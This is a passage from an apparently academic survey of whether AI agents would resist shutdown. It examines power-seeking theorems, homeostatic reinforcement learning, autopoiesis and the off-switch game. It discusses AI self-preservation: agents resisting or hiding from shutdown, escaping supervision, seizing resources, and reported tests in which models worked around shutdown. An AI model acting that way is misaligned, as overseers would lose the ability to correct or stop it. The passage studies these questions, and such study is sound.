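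The theorem itself doesn't require independent rewards. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 4 and the other three outcomes have 3, 2 and 1, so the agent prefers shutdown. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards to the outcomes. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, and another outcome gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense: for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set of outcomes as favour the smaller one.

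They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible reward functions. If each outcome's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in shutdown gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose among the other three outcomes gets 3/4, the average of the largest of three random draws. The calculation includes no reward for survival itself, so the agent stays on only because the best of three draws usually beats a single draw.

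In this example, a one-off loss of reward from resisting shutdown makes no difference, because the agent averages its reward over an unlimited future. But if staying on lowers its reward by *c* at every step, perhaps because it has to keep hiding, the proportion of reward functions that favour staying on is 3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4. At *c* = 0.25 this is almost exactly half, so a moderate, lasting penalty is enough to remove the tendency to stay on.

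Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe all the relevant facts. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so in practice we shouldn't treat all rearrangements of it as equally likely. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), addresses the first of these limits by extending the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. A harder problem is whether counting reward functions is informative at all.

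### Counting sheep

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how easily we can change the count by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something pointless, such as counting sheep. If we add 97 such states to the workshop, the library and the garden, 97 reward functions in 100 favour Dreamland.

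Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two bad options. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then engineers could neutralise dangerous agents by telling them about it. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them similarly. But then we could no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of states on each side, and the original argument relied on that number.

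The second option seems right. Goals tend to concern the differences between factories, books and cured patients, whereas one sheep-counting state is as good as another. This is a reasonable belief about the goals AI systems are likely to have, but the theorem can't establish it because it doesn't follow from the symmetry of the environment.

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its actual values, not on rearrangements of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and assigns these outcomes 1 and −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would prefer to rob her. Once blackmail and murder are added as options, most rearrangements favour some crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one. His upbringing and capacity for moral learning explain his values, and the number of crimes available does not. Training plays the corresponding role in an AI agent.

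In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to account for training in the theory, an attempt that Thorstad (2026) examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that produces optimal behaviour in training, so the rewards could be anything in a situation unlike those in training. For every reward function that favours shutdown, swapping two rewards gives an equally likely one that favours another state the agent can keep returning to. The more such states there are, the less likely the agent is to favour shutdown.

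Thorstad's counterexample involves an unattended albino snake. A model that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will also know not to steal the albino snake, because it has learned something about theft. Similarly, a model might have learned enough from familiar requests to stop that it would comply with an unfamiliar one.

This is a good objection to treating all the reward functions as equally likely. But what a model learns in training can also generalise to resisting shutdown. Chin (2026) reports in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that researchers at Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, have suggested that rewarding models for correct answers in mathematics and coding may teach them to work around obstacles. A model with that habit might treat a shutdown as another obstacle. Which lesson a model learns is an empirical question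 that the theorems don't settle.

### Agents with random goals

The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis is still partly right, and tries to state it without relying on rewards or unlimited futures. In Tarsney (2025), *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, an agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility. Its utility function is random in the weak sense that no outcome is favoured beforehand, no utility function is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent among all the outcomes.

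At any point in the tree, the agent can bring about certain lotteries, each a set of probabilities for the outcomes. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. He proves that if one option offers every lottery that another does, plus some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose the wider option. If the wider option extends the range in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1.

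Survival seems to fit this pattern. Destroying an agent leaves it with one lottery, whatever happens without it. A surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can usually do other things too. This result is stronger than the three-in-four result in the earlier example because the surviving agent keeps what shutdown would have given it, whereas an agent that chose the garden at the junction gave up the reward for shutdown.

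The possibility of a successor is a problem for this argument too. If switching an agent off frees its servers for a better model, the agent can't produce the same result by staying on and doing nothing, because the better model never gets the servers. Shutdown would then offer a lottery that the surviving agent lacks, so Tarsney's ranking would no longer apply. An agent that could switch itself off later would lose less by waiting, so it might still have a reason to delay.

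Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will do. With four outcomes, suppose an agent can either eliminate one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/3, or pick one outcome to get with probability 1/2 and leave 1/6 for each of the rest. If it hates one outcome and is fully satisfied with any of the other three, the first option is worth 1 to it and the second 5/6. If it wants only one outcome, the first is worth 1/3 and the second 1/2. Predicting which option a random agent is more likely to take therefore requires knowing more about how its goals arose.

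Real decisions about shutdown may often be like this. An agent might have to choose between continuing under close supervision and escaping to a few slow computers, and each would let it do things the other wouldn't. Tarsney expects the convergence thesis to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would be useful for almost any goal, and much less about future agents if they live among many other powerful actors, as people do now.

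In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers an agent with random desires and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He finds that such desires bias the agent towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires and towards choices that leave it more options later, but he does not include survival among these biases. Clark quotes his conclusion that we should not give "better than even odds" that the agent will promote its own survival.

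A bias towards more choices may not produce a bias towards survival, even though a dead agent has no choices. In a reply to critics, Gallow points out that two of his biases conflict here. An early action that allows more choices later features in more of the agent's possible plans, which favours it, but it also leaves more to chance, which counts against it. He had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular case.

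The junction helps show why the odds vary so much from one model to another. If staying on led only to the garden, random rewards would favour it over shutdown half the time. They favour it three times in four because an agent that stays on can choose among three places. Random goals therefore favour survival to the extent that the agent can steer later events, and an agent with little control over its future has little more reason to stay on than to stop.

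Clark avoids the question of random goals. Suppose an agent's goal is to monitor a reservoir until March, and it must keep operating to do so. If it is switched off in January, it achieves less of its goal. This follows from the goal itself, so it holds for that agent even if most possible goals don't favour survival.

Clark's argument is hard to fault, partly because it assumes a lot. Its conclusion doesn't follow if another agent could take over the monitoring, because the goal then doesn't require this agent to keep operating. Clark also accepts that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". Still, starting from a particular agent's goal seems more useful than starting from all possible goals, because developers often know roughly what task they have assigned and can ask whether anything else would complete it.

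### More than one goal

An agent may have an incentive to do something and still not do it. Thorstad separates three claims that writers often treat as one. The first is that certain means, such as money or survival, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will pursue those means. The third is that these agents will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad has many uses for money, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

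The same applies to shutdown. Staying on might help an agent finish the accounts but conflict with its goal of respecting what its operators want. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that we therefore need to know all of the agent's goals and how much weight each one has. We can include harm to other goals in the cost when we use the condition for resisting, but then we can't apply the condition without knowing what those goals are.

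*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and questions whether the agent has an overriding goal. In convergence scenarios, the agent is usually a unified optimiser whose one goal determines everything else it pursues. A language model selects its answers partly at random from plausible continuations of a conversation, guided by everything that came before. This is a good reason to doubt that such a model pursues one secret goal across millions of conversations, but a weaker reason to doubt that an agent told to fix a program will pursue that goal for an afternoon, and someone could try to switch it off in that time.

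Elliott Thornley has proved a theorem that concerns a single agent and doesn't involve counting goals. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. Thornley assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the consequences. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will try to press the button if it prefers the reverse.

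Thorstad replies with a story about his dog, which has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but drops it when told to. An artificial agent could likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when someone asks it to. The agent can also learn from the request, because people who urgently want to stop it may know that it is about to cause serious harm. In terms of the condition, the request could make continuing look less valuable, or give an agent that cares about what people want more reason not to resist.

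How much this helps depends on the agent. An agent already certain about what to do would learn little from a request, and one with no concern for its operators would lose nothing by ignoring it. Thorstad regards these as substantial assumptions that need a defense before anyone draws conclusions about catastrophe. That seems fair, though the assumptions don't seem outlandish, since people regularly ignore warnings when they are confident and have a job to finish.

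Thorstad also points out that an agent that avoids being switched off is not necessarily trying to take over the world. He reads the results of Turner and colleagues as an argument about avoiding shutdown, with only a conjecture linking that to a takeover. Tarsney doesn't defend the whole argument for catastrophe, but he thinks exact odds matter less when the stakes are this high. In his view, a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad would object that ignorance about possible goals doesn't justify any such figure for an agent that people have trained.

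### A drive that ends with the job

These arguments support an instrumental drive, so an agent loses this reason to keep running once its task is done or something else will do it just as well. Thorstad mentions tests in which models stopped resisting shutdown when they learned that a more capable system would replace them. We would expect this of an instrumental drive, although clearer instructions could also explain it.

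Some goals can never be completed. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible always has another one to make, so it might resist shutdown for as long as an agent that valued survival for its own sake. Doubt about whether a goal has been met could have a similar effect. The agent with the accounts might keep checking them because another pass would raise the chance that they are correct from 0.998 to 0.999. If correct accounts are worth 100 to the agent, that improvement is worth 0.1, so the agent would resist shutdown if it lost nothing by resisting, but not if it lost 5.

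An instrumental drive also need not be a drive to preserve the agent itself, because the agent has reason to protect whatever will achieve its goal. That could be another instance of the same model, a successor or a team of people.

It is also unclear whether the agent must protect its goal. Omohundro expected agents to guard their utility functions, but Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent could let its developers retrain it without being irrational, and its reason to keep running could disappear with the old goal. Engineers might also design agents from the start to accept shutdown.

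An instrumental drive can even give an agent a reason to destroy itself. Suppose the agent has a 0.9 probability of finishing the accounts if it runs its hardware normally, and a 0.95 probability if it runs the hardware so hard that it burns out just afterwards. If finishing them is its only goal, it will choose the second option.

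## The argument that self-maintenance already involves caring about survival

An agent that burns out its hardware to finish the accounts gives up nothing it values. Some biologists and philosophers think organisms are different because an organism consists of the processes that keep it going. On their view, a drive to persist requires neither a history of selection nor a goal that survival would serve. If a chemist assembled a working bacterium from scratch, it would have needs immediately, even though it had no ancestors and nobody had given it a task.

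### Metabolism and need

Maturana and Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-production, in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components those processes depend on and a boundary that separates the network from its surroundings. In a cell, enzymes help build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars and relies on other firms for its machines and walls.

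Maturana and Varela at first meant this only to describe a mechanism, and they denied that it gave cells any purpose. The idea of purpose came from the philosopher Hans Jonas. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he pointed out that a stone remains the same stone by keeping its matter, whereas an organism has to keep replacing its matter to remain the same organism. The organism doesn't depend on any particular batch of matter, but it always needs more. Once something can fail to get what it needs, some things in the world are good for it and others are bad. Jonas thought concern began there, and that even the simplest organisms had an early form of it, as Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward explain in *Lived experience and cognitive science*.

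Varela adopted much of this near the end of his life, and it now appears throughout enactivism, a school of cognitive science. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, enactivists hold that minds arise from self-creating, self-sustaining activity that is precarious, meaning roughly that it will stop unless the system keeps it going.

The first part of this argument is fairly secure. A bacterium exists only while its metabolism continues, and its metabolism needs sugar, so sugar is good for the bacterium whether or not anyone observes it. The step from "sugar keeps the bacterium going" to "sugar matters to the bacterium" is harder to defend, because wax also keeps a candle flame going and hardly anyone thinks wax matters to the flame.

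*On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021) makes a similar objection using autocatalysis, in which the product of a chemical reaction speeds up that reaction. It argues that such reactions meet the defining features of autopoiesis but have no purposes. A defender could reply that most of them don't build a boundary, but it isn't obvious why a membrane would give them a purpose.

The same paper argues that theories of this kind can't identify who ultimately benefits from the activity, a difficulty that arises even for organisms. When a tadpole becomes a frog, the cells in its tail destroy themselves by an orderly internal process. Each of those cells was maintaining itself, so if self-maintenance involves a stake in one's own survival, the cells act against their own interests. To say that they serve the frog, we need a reason to treat the frog as the thing with the stake, and a cell's self-production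 doesn't provide one.

### Two cells with the same amount of sugar

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo shares Jonas's aim but thinks autopoiesis can't achieve it alone. His 2005 paper *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency* argues that autopoiesis has to be combined with adaptivity, a system's ability to regulate itself with respect to the limits of its viability.

Under the definition of autopoiesis, a cell either produces itself or it doesn't, so a well-fed cell and one about to starve count equally. A cell might also withstand many disturbances simply because it is robust, then fall apart under a bigger one, without ever having responded to one condition as better than another.

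Suppose a cell dies when its energy store falls below 10 units. Two cells each have 40 units, but one is gaining a unit a minute and the other is losing one, so the second will reach the limit in half an hour. An adaptive cell detects that it is heading toward the limit and changes its behavior before it gets there, perhaps by swimming elsewhere or by shutting down processes that use a lot of energy. Bacteria that steer according to their own metabolic rate do something close to this.

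Adaptivity accounts for how a cell can do well or badly while it is still alive, and Di Paolo uses it to explain health, behaviour and agency. Biologists can also look for it in experiments. The drawback is that engineers can build something very like it. A laptop that forecasts when its battery will run out and dims its screen in time is also responding to a trend toward a limit. Di Paolo can exclude the laptop because it doesn't produce itself, but then caring requires both adaptivity and self-production, and we still need to know why the two together amount to caring when neither does alone.

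### Scrambling what a cell knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use physics to give a more formal version of the idea. They define when information means something to the system that has it. Economists usually say that information is valuable if it helps someone reach a goal, but then an outsider has to specify the goal. Many biologists use natural selection, which leaves out anything without ancestors. Kolchinsky and Wolpert instead use the system's continued existence, so their test applies equally to rocks, hurricanes and cells.

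They first choose negative entropy as a measure of how well a system is persisting. Entropy measures how widely a system's probability is spread over its possible states, and it matters because living states are so rare. By one estimate they cite, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2^46,000,000. If a cell could be in almost any of those arrangements, it is almost certainly dead. Low entropy is therefore necessary for staying alive but doesn't guarantee it.

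The test then compares two versions of the same history. In one, the system starts with whatever information it has about its surroundings. In the other, the experimenter scrambles that information and lets everything else run as before. If viability ends up lower in the scrambled version, the information was helping the system persist.

For example, a cell might be in a drop of water with food on either the left or the right, with equal chances. The cell senses which side has more food and swims that way. If it reaches the food, it ends up in one of 4 living states, all equally likely. If it doesn't, it dies and ends up in one of 1,024 dead states. A cell that always finds the food has an entropy of 2 bits, since 4 is 2², and so a viability of −2. If the signal is scrambled, the cell still senses a direction and swims, but the direction has nothing to do with the food. It then dies half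 the time, so its entropy rises to 7 bits and its viability falls to −7, which means the information was worth 5 bits of viability.

| What the cell does with the signal | Viability with the true signal | Viability with a scrambled signal | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swims toward the food | −2 | −7 | 5 |
| Swims at random | −7 | −7 | 0 |
| Swims away from the food | −10 | −7 | −3 |

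The last row describes a mutant that Kolchinsky and Wolpert also discuss. It would do better if it knew nothing. They see such cases as a strength of the theory, because anything that carries meaning should be able to mislead.

A cell may also have information that makes no difference to its survival, such as how bright the water is. Kolchinsky and Wolpert separate out the useful part by scrambling as much of the information as possible without lowering viability. In their simulation, food lies in one of five places in a row, and the agent starts in the middle, knowing exactly where the food is. It therefore has log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of information. But the agent can eat anything within one place of itself, so it doesn't need to distinguish among the three middle places, and only about 1.37 bits are meaningful to it.

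Rocks score close to zero, because a rock moved to a different field lasts just as long. A hurricane also scores close to zero if it is moved to another stretch of warm ocean. A bird that has hidden its winter food scores high, because it will probably starve if moved to a strange forest. The score is a good way to separate things that merely last from things that use what they know to last.

It isn't quite the inner stake Jonas had in mind, though. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the measure of viability, the timescale, and the line between the system and its environment. They defend their choice of measure by arguing that existence is a precondition for almost any goal, and they hope researchers will eventually derive the measure from the system's own behaviour. A system can also change into something else while its entropy stays low. As they point out, humans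 and rhinoceroses both have low entropy, so a person who turned into a rhinoceros would have persisted by this measure.

They also set aside what internal models a system has. If we measure viability by remaining charge, a sweeping robot that follows a simple rule does well on the test, since its battery will run out if someone scrambles its record of where the dock is. The test can therefore detect an as-if drive, but it can't show whether the robot wants anything.

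### Agents that get hungry

Engineers can also try to build the stake in. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and the designer decides what earns reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, defined reward by the needs of the body. An animal has set points for variables such as temperature and blood sugar. Let *D* be its distance from those set points. The reward for a step is then

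reward = β × (*D* before − *D* after),

where β is a positive constant. A body that should be at 37 degrees and warms from 34 to 35 earns β. If it is already at 37, warming by a degree costs it β. The same meal is likewise rewarding to a hungry animal and unpleasant to a full one.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that seeking this reward is equivalent to seeking physiological stability. We can see roughly why by adding up all the future rewards. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ, slightly less than 1, for each step of delay. The total then comes to

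β × [*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)].

The agent can't change its starting distance, *D*₀, so the only way to increase the total is to keep the later distances small.

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that engineers build machines on this principle. According to *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025), they argue that machines that must keep their bodies within a viable range gain a kind of vulnerability and self-preservation similar to that of living beings. Man has since tested simple versions in simulation. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), Yoshida and Man define vulnerability as a loop in which an agent's condition affects its ability to maintain that condition, so that "it gets harder to take care of oneself as one falls apart".

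Their simplest experiment copies a study of capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh, in which one monkey had food and could share it. Each of two simulated agents has either high or low energy, and high energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 at each step. One agent can eat the food or pass it to its partner, which cannot act. The run ends if either agent stays at low energy for ten steps in a row.

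The agent with the food learned to keep eating and let its partner starve, even when it could observe the partner's energy. It started to share only when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's distance from its set point to the agent's own, so that the partner's hunger counted as partly its own. In a larger world, where the agent had to infer its partner's hunger from outward signs, pairs with this coupling lasted about 2,100 to 2,800 steps on average. Pairs in which the agent inferred the hunger but lacked the coupling lasted about 350.

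Yoshida and Man were studying how cooperation arises, but their result is at least as relevant to survival. When the partner starved, the run ended for both agents. A run could last 2,000 steps, but a partner that starts with high energy and gets no food lasts about twenty on average. The agent with the food still learned not to share it, which shortened its own run by a factor of about a hundred.

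The reward formula explains this. An agent that stays at its set point earns nothing, because its distance from that point isn't changing, and an agent that has stopped running also earns nothing. From the set point, the distance can only increase, so continuing to run can never be better than stopping. A hungry agent has a reason to keep running, because eating would earn it reward, but that reason disappears once it has eaten. The agents in this experiment had learned to keep a variable in range, which is different from learning to persist. An engineer could add a penalty for dying, but the drive to persist would then come from the engineer rather than from self-maintenance.

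*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues that vulnerable, mortal agents could come to care about others, because an agent unsure of its own control over the world may come to include reliable partners in what it counts as itself. Yoshida and Man came close to testing this in another experiment, where two agents moved around an open two-dimensional field and collected food. Either agent could have an accident that left it unable to move, and it then needed its partner to feed it. This vulnerability gave each agent something to gain from a healthy partner, but without the coupling they still didn't learn to help. These were small networks in a very simple world, so a more capable agent might work out the benefits of cooperation.

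Most other recent work consists of frameworks and proposals. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends the approach for autonomous robots. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes an architecture in which the reward depends on the probability that internal states stay in range, which a designer could tie to the agent's survival. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) proposes testing AI models in settings with simulated energy and temperature, where they would sometimes have to interrupt a task to rest or look for food. This test would be useful, but a language model might pass simply because it had read that hungry characters look for food.

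### Thermostats and steam engines

A thermostat also keeps a variable near a set point, and nobody thinks it cares about the temperature. Defenders of the view can correctly reply that a thermostat doesn't produce itself, but the thermostat remains a problem for any theory that treats staying within limits as a sign of a mind.

The best-known theory of this kind is the free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Anything that lasts must spend most of its time in a limited range of states. We can describe it as expecting to be in those states and acting to avoid surprises, as a fish "expects" to be in water. Free energy is a quantity never smaller than the surprise, so a system that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprises small. It can lower its free energy by improving its predictions or by acting on the world to make them come true. On this description,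 anything that persists looks as if it predicts and acts in order to persist.

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, showed how little this might mean by applying it to the Watt governor, which controls the speed of a steam engine. Two heavy balls hang from hinged arms on a spindle that the engine turns. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and lift the arms, which gradually closes the steam valve. The engine then slows, the balls drop and the valve opens again.

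Baltieri and colleagues described the governor as an agent that observes the angle of its arms, expects a certain angle and moves the valve to reduce the difference. They wrote down its free energy, which depends mainly on the squared prediction errors, and derived how the governor would act to reduce those errors. With a few simplifying assumptions, this produced the equation that engineers already use for the engine near its steady speed. So we could say that the governor predicts and acts, but we would learn nothing new about how it will move. They also noted that we could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

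They conclude that virtually any system fits such a description, so the theory may explain little about minds, although they still consider it a useful mathematical tool. This seems right, and it weakens any attempt to derive a will to live from the free energy principle. It is less of a problem for Di Paolo's argument, because he also requires the system to produce itself.

Suppose an inventor powers a thermostat by the warmth of the room, so that it fails for good if the room gets too cold. Keeping the room warm now keeps the thermostat running, but it does exactly what it did before. The inventor then adds a circuit that detects when the thermostat's power is falling and turns up the heating early. This gives the thermostat something like adaptivity and will make it last longer, but the circuit still only responds to a falling voltage. If the owner orders a replacement, the thermostat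 will do nothing about it before someone unscrews it from the wall.

A system that reacted to the order would be importantly different. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes between being a model of one's surroundings, as an observer might say of the governor, and having a model, as brains probably do. A system that has a model may be able to consider what would happen if things were different. According to the paper, crediting a system with a model is justified if it leads to new, testable predictions. For survival, a suitable test would be whether the system responds to a threat that it has never met and that hasn't yet affected any variable it regulates. A person who reads that their house is going to be demolished passes this test easily, while a bacterium fails it even if it is good at following sugar.

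By this standard, regulation becomes something like a will when a system represents its own continuation and can act on that representation before anything goes wrong. Followers of Jonas would say this is too strict, because concern exists in a simple form long before a creature can represent anything. Villalobos and Ward consider that view anthropomorphic. They worry that enactivists are attributing human experience to cells and will damage their scientific credibility by doing so. A published reply, *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity*, maintains that enactivism does try to give a rigorous scientific justification for its claims about purpose.

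Villalobos and Ward seem to have the stronger argument. We know from our own experience that hunger can matter to the one who is hungry, and we have good reason to think the same is true of animals with similar nervous systems. Extending this to bacteria requires assuming that metabolism itself makes hunger matter, and no experiment described so far tests that assumption.

### Backups

Even if Jonas was right about cells, it is unclear whether software could have the same kind of stake, since people can copy it, pause it and restore it from a backup. Yoshida and Man's agents show the problem. Their "energy" was a number that the simulation reduced a little at each step, and when it ran too low, the agent died and the simulation reset. The learning network was unharmed by these deaths and, unlike an animal, could learn from them, over as many as 20 million steps.

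But copying may matter less than it seems. Whether a copy exists depends partly on people's choices. An engineer could store a robot's learned behaviour only in its own memory and have that memory erased when the battery runs out, making the loss permanent. And if surgeons could somehow back up a person's brain, that person would still get hungry. The ability to be paused doesn't clearly separate machines from living things either, because bacterial spores can lie dormant for many years with almost no metabolism and then revive. It seems more important that the number labelled "energy" corresponds to something the machine really needs. Man and Damasio's original proposal involved soft robots, whose bodies could suffer real damage.

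In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) thinks even this would not be enough if an ordinary digital computer controlled the robot. He accepts that a homeostatic reward could lead a system to "want" to avoid death, and he finds a "paperclip stabilizer" somewhat less alarming than a paperclip maximiser. But the program sets in advance both the reward and how the agent responds to it, and nothing in the agent gives it a motive to change either. Living creatures, by contrast, can change their own habits, set points and sometimes even innate fears.

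Kiefer traces this to the hardware. A digital computer suppresses the random fluctuations in its components so that every bit is clearly a 0 or a 1. In an organism, he argues, small fluctuations affect what the whole organism does, and desire depends on this. Real motivation therefore requires "mortal computation", in which the software cannot outlive its hardware. If so, AI developers face a trade-off, because the easy copying that helps digital systems become knowledgeable also prevents them from wanting anything.

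It isn't clear why noise should make the difference. A digital agent could base some of its decisions on random numbers from a noisy circuit, but Kiefer regards this as only a first step, because in living things the variability runs through the whole system. Yet it isn't obvious that adding more noise would turn behaviour into desire. Kiefer's notion of life is also extremely broad. He offers a fire as a pure illustration of it, and he acknowledges that on his account plankton are deeply aligned with human beings, which he takes as a sign of the account's limits. If plankton have the right kind of motivation, we would learn very little about how a machine would behave from knowing that it has it too.

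Kiefer also doesn't think real motivation amounts to self-preservation at any cost. He regards rigid devotion to maintaining one's own structure as typical of cancer, and he thinks living things are fundamentally open to change, including the change that comes with dying. So even writers who locate motivation in life itself disagree about whether it aims at survival.

They mostly agree about current AI. Kiefer thinks that today's systems can't truly care about anything because they aren't alive, and that there may be no coherent agent at the level where people see intelligence. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* describes current systems as lacking vulnerability and mortality, and suggests that this helps explain why AI still copes badly with open-ended situations. A large language model has no internal variable that it must keep in range to go on answering.

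If these writers are right, a chatbot that pleads for its life has nothing at stake, but it might still be hard to switch off. Kiefer himself describes how a powerful text predictor with no real desires might seize resources to ensure that it received only easily predicted inputs. Staying on would help it do this, whether or not it cared about surviving.

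## The argument that capable AI need not care about its own survival

Kiefer thinks today's AI systems can't care about anything because they aren't alive. Other writers reach a similar conclusion from how people make AI. They accept that an AI system could be extremely intelligent, but see no reason it would care whether it survives.

### Intelligence without natural selection

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that animals want to survive because natural selection built that instinct into their nervous systems. They compare intelligence to horns and sharp claws, which can help an animal survive but don't make it want to. Because AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, Zador and LeCun conclude that intelligence and survival are "decoupled" in AI, so its intelligence can serve whatever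 goals people choose.

They also point out that intelligent animals don't all try to dominate each other. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans mostly live alone. Because males of both species sometimes fight over mates, Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. But this evidence is only about dominance, and a female elephant that doesn't try to dominate her herd will still run from a fire.

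A more serious problem is that Omohundro's argument is about AI pursuing goals that people chose. His chess robot has no instincts either, but it resists being unplugged because it can't win at chess once it's off. Zador and LeCun give a good reason to doubt that AI has a final drive to survive like ours, but they don't address the instrumental drive.

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), the engineer Eric Drexler compares what evolution and AI training select for. Evolution selects whole organisms, which must keep themselves alive long enough to reproduce. AI training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors on training tasks. Engineers also choose architectures and training methods according to how well the resulting models perform. None of this rewards a system for lasting. Even a half-trained model that performs badly is useful,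 because the next adjustment starts from it, whereas an organism that dies before reproducing leaves no descendants.

Drexler adds that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. This is a good reply to the story of the chess robot, whose utility function counts all the games it could win in the future, because a program that has learned to win its current game may have no tendency to bring about another.

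Many AI products also contain no lasting individual that could preserve itself. A single product might start dozens of models for a brief task and stop them afterwards. If a fleet of machines pools what each one learns, the knowledge lasts even though the individual machines may not. An agent running a three-day calculation will do better if it saves its work and avoids crashing its own server, so Drexler seems to go too far when he says he thinks a self with a drive to preserve itself isn't useful for performing tasks. But the drive this agent needs is very limited and ends with the calculation.

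In January 2026, Drexler revised the essay and gave it a less sweeping title, *The Resource Frame*. The new version states outright that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways, and that arguments for instrumental convergence are correct when their conditions hold. The main condition is that a system acts on final goals rather than merely reasoning about them. Drexler thinks people can often keep systems from meeting that condition by dividing up the work so that no single model needs to pursue the whole project. Some models would draft plans, people would choose among them, and other models would carry out parts of the chosen one with limited authority and resources. Further models would check the results so that people could revise the plan.

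Drexler also argues that his opponents have more to prove, because they need to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he needs to show only that some designs don't. This is right if the question is whether a drive to persist is inevitable, but it doesn't tell us how likely one is. The drive doesn't have to be inevitable to be worrying, because one company that builds a dangerous agent could do great harm even if all the others follow Drexler's advice.

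### Two meanings of "goal"

Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* (2026) that the word "goal" also confuses the debate because it has two senses. The goals of evolved creatures are "non-negotiable, context-invariant drives", which come with a sense of self and a deep impulse to preserve it. The goals of digital systems are narrow targets that depend on context and involve no self. When people hear that an AI has a goal, they imagine the kind that evolved creatures have.

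Boudry's example is deception. A moth with deceptive wing markings doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but the deception serves its genes, because moths that fool more predators leave more copies of them. Boudry sees no similar benefit for a deployed language model, since fooling a user doesn't affect its future copying. He therefore considers its deception a mere appearance, like a chatbot's declaration of love, though he accepts that the appearance can still be worrying.

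The distinction is useful, but some agents' goals fall between the two kinds. Clark's reservoir monitor has a narrow goal that people gave it and needs no sense of self, but it can still have a reason to keep operating. Human drives are also more negotiable than Boudry suggests, since people sometimes give up their lives for their children or their country.

Boudry quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who expects that even a superintelligent AI would simply wait for input. That may be true of an AI that nobody has given a task, but the dispute about shutdown mostly concerns agents that already have one.

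### The off-switch game

Some designs might let an agent have a goal, plan ahead and understand exactly what its off switch does, yet still leave the switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose goal is to do whatever its owner wants, but which isn't sure what that is. Suppose it has planned a holiday for her. It can book the holiday without asking, switch itself off, or show her the plan and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off.

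The robot thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the holiday is worth 10 to her and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10. Its options are then worth:

- **Booking at once:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- **Switching itself off:** 0
- **Waiting for a well-informed owner:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

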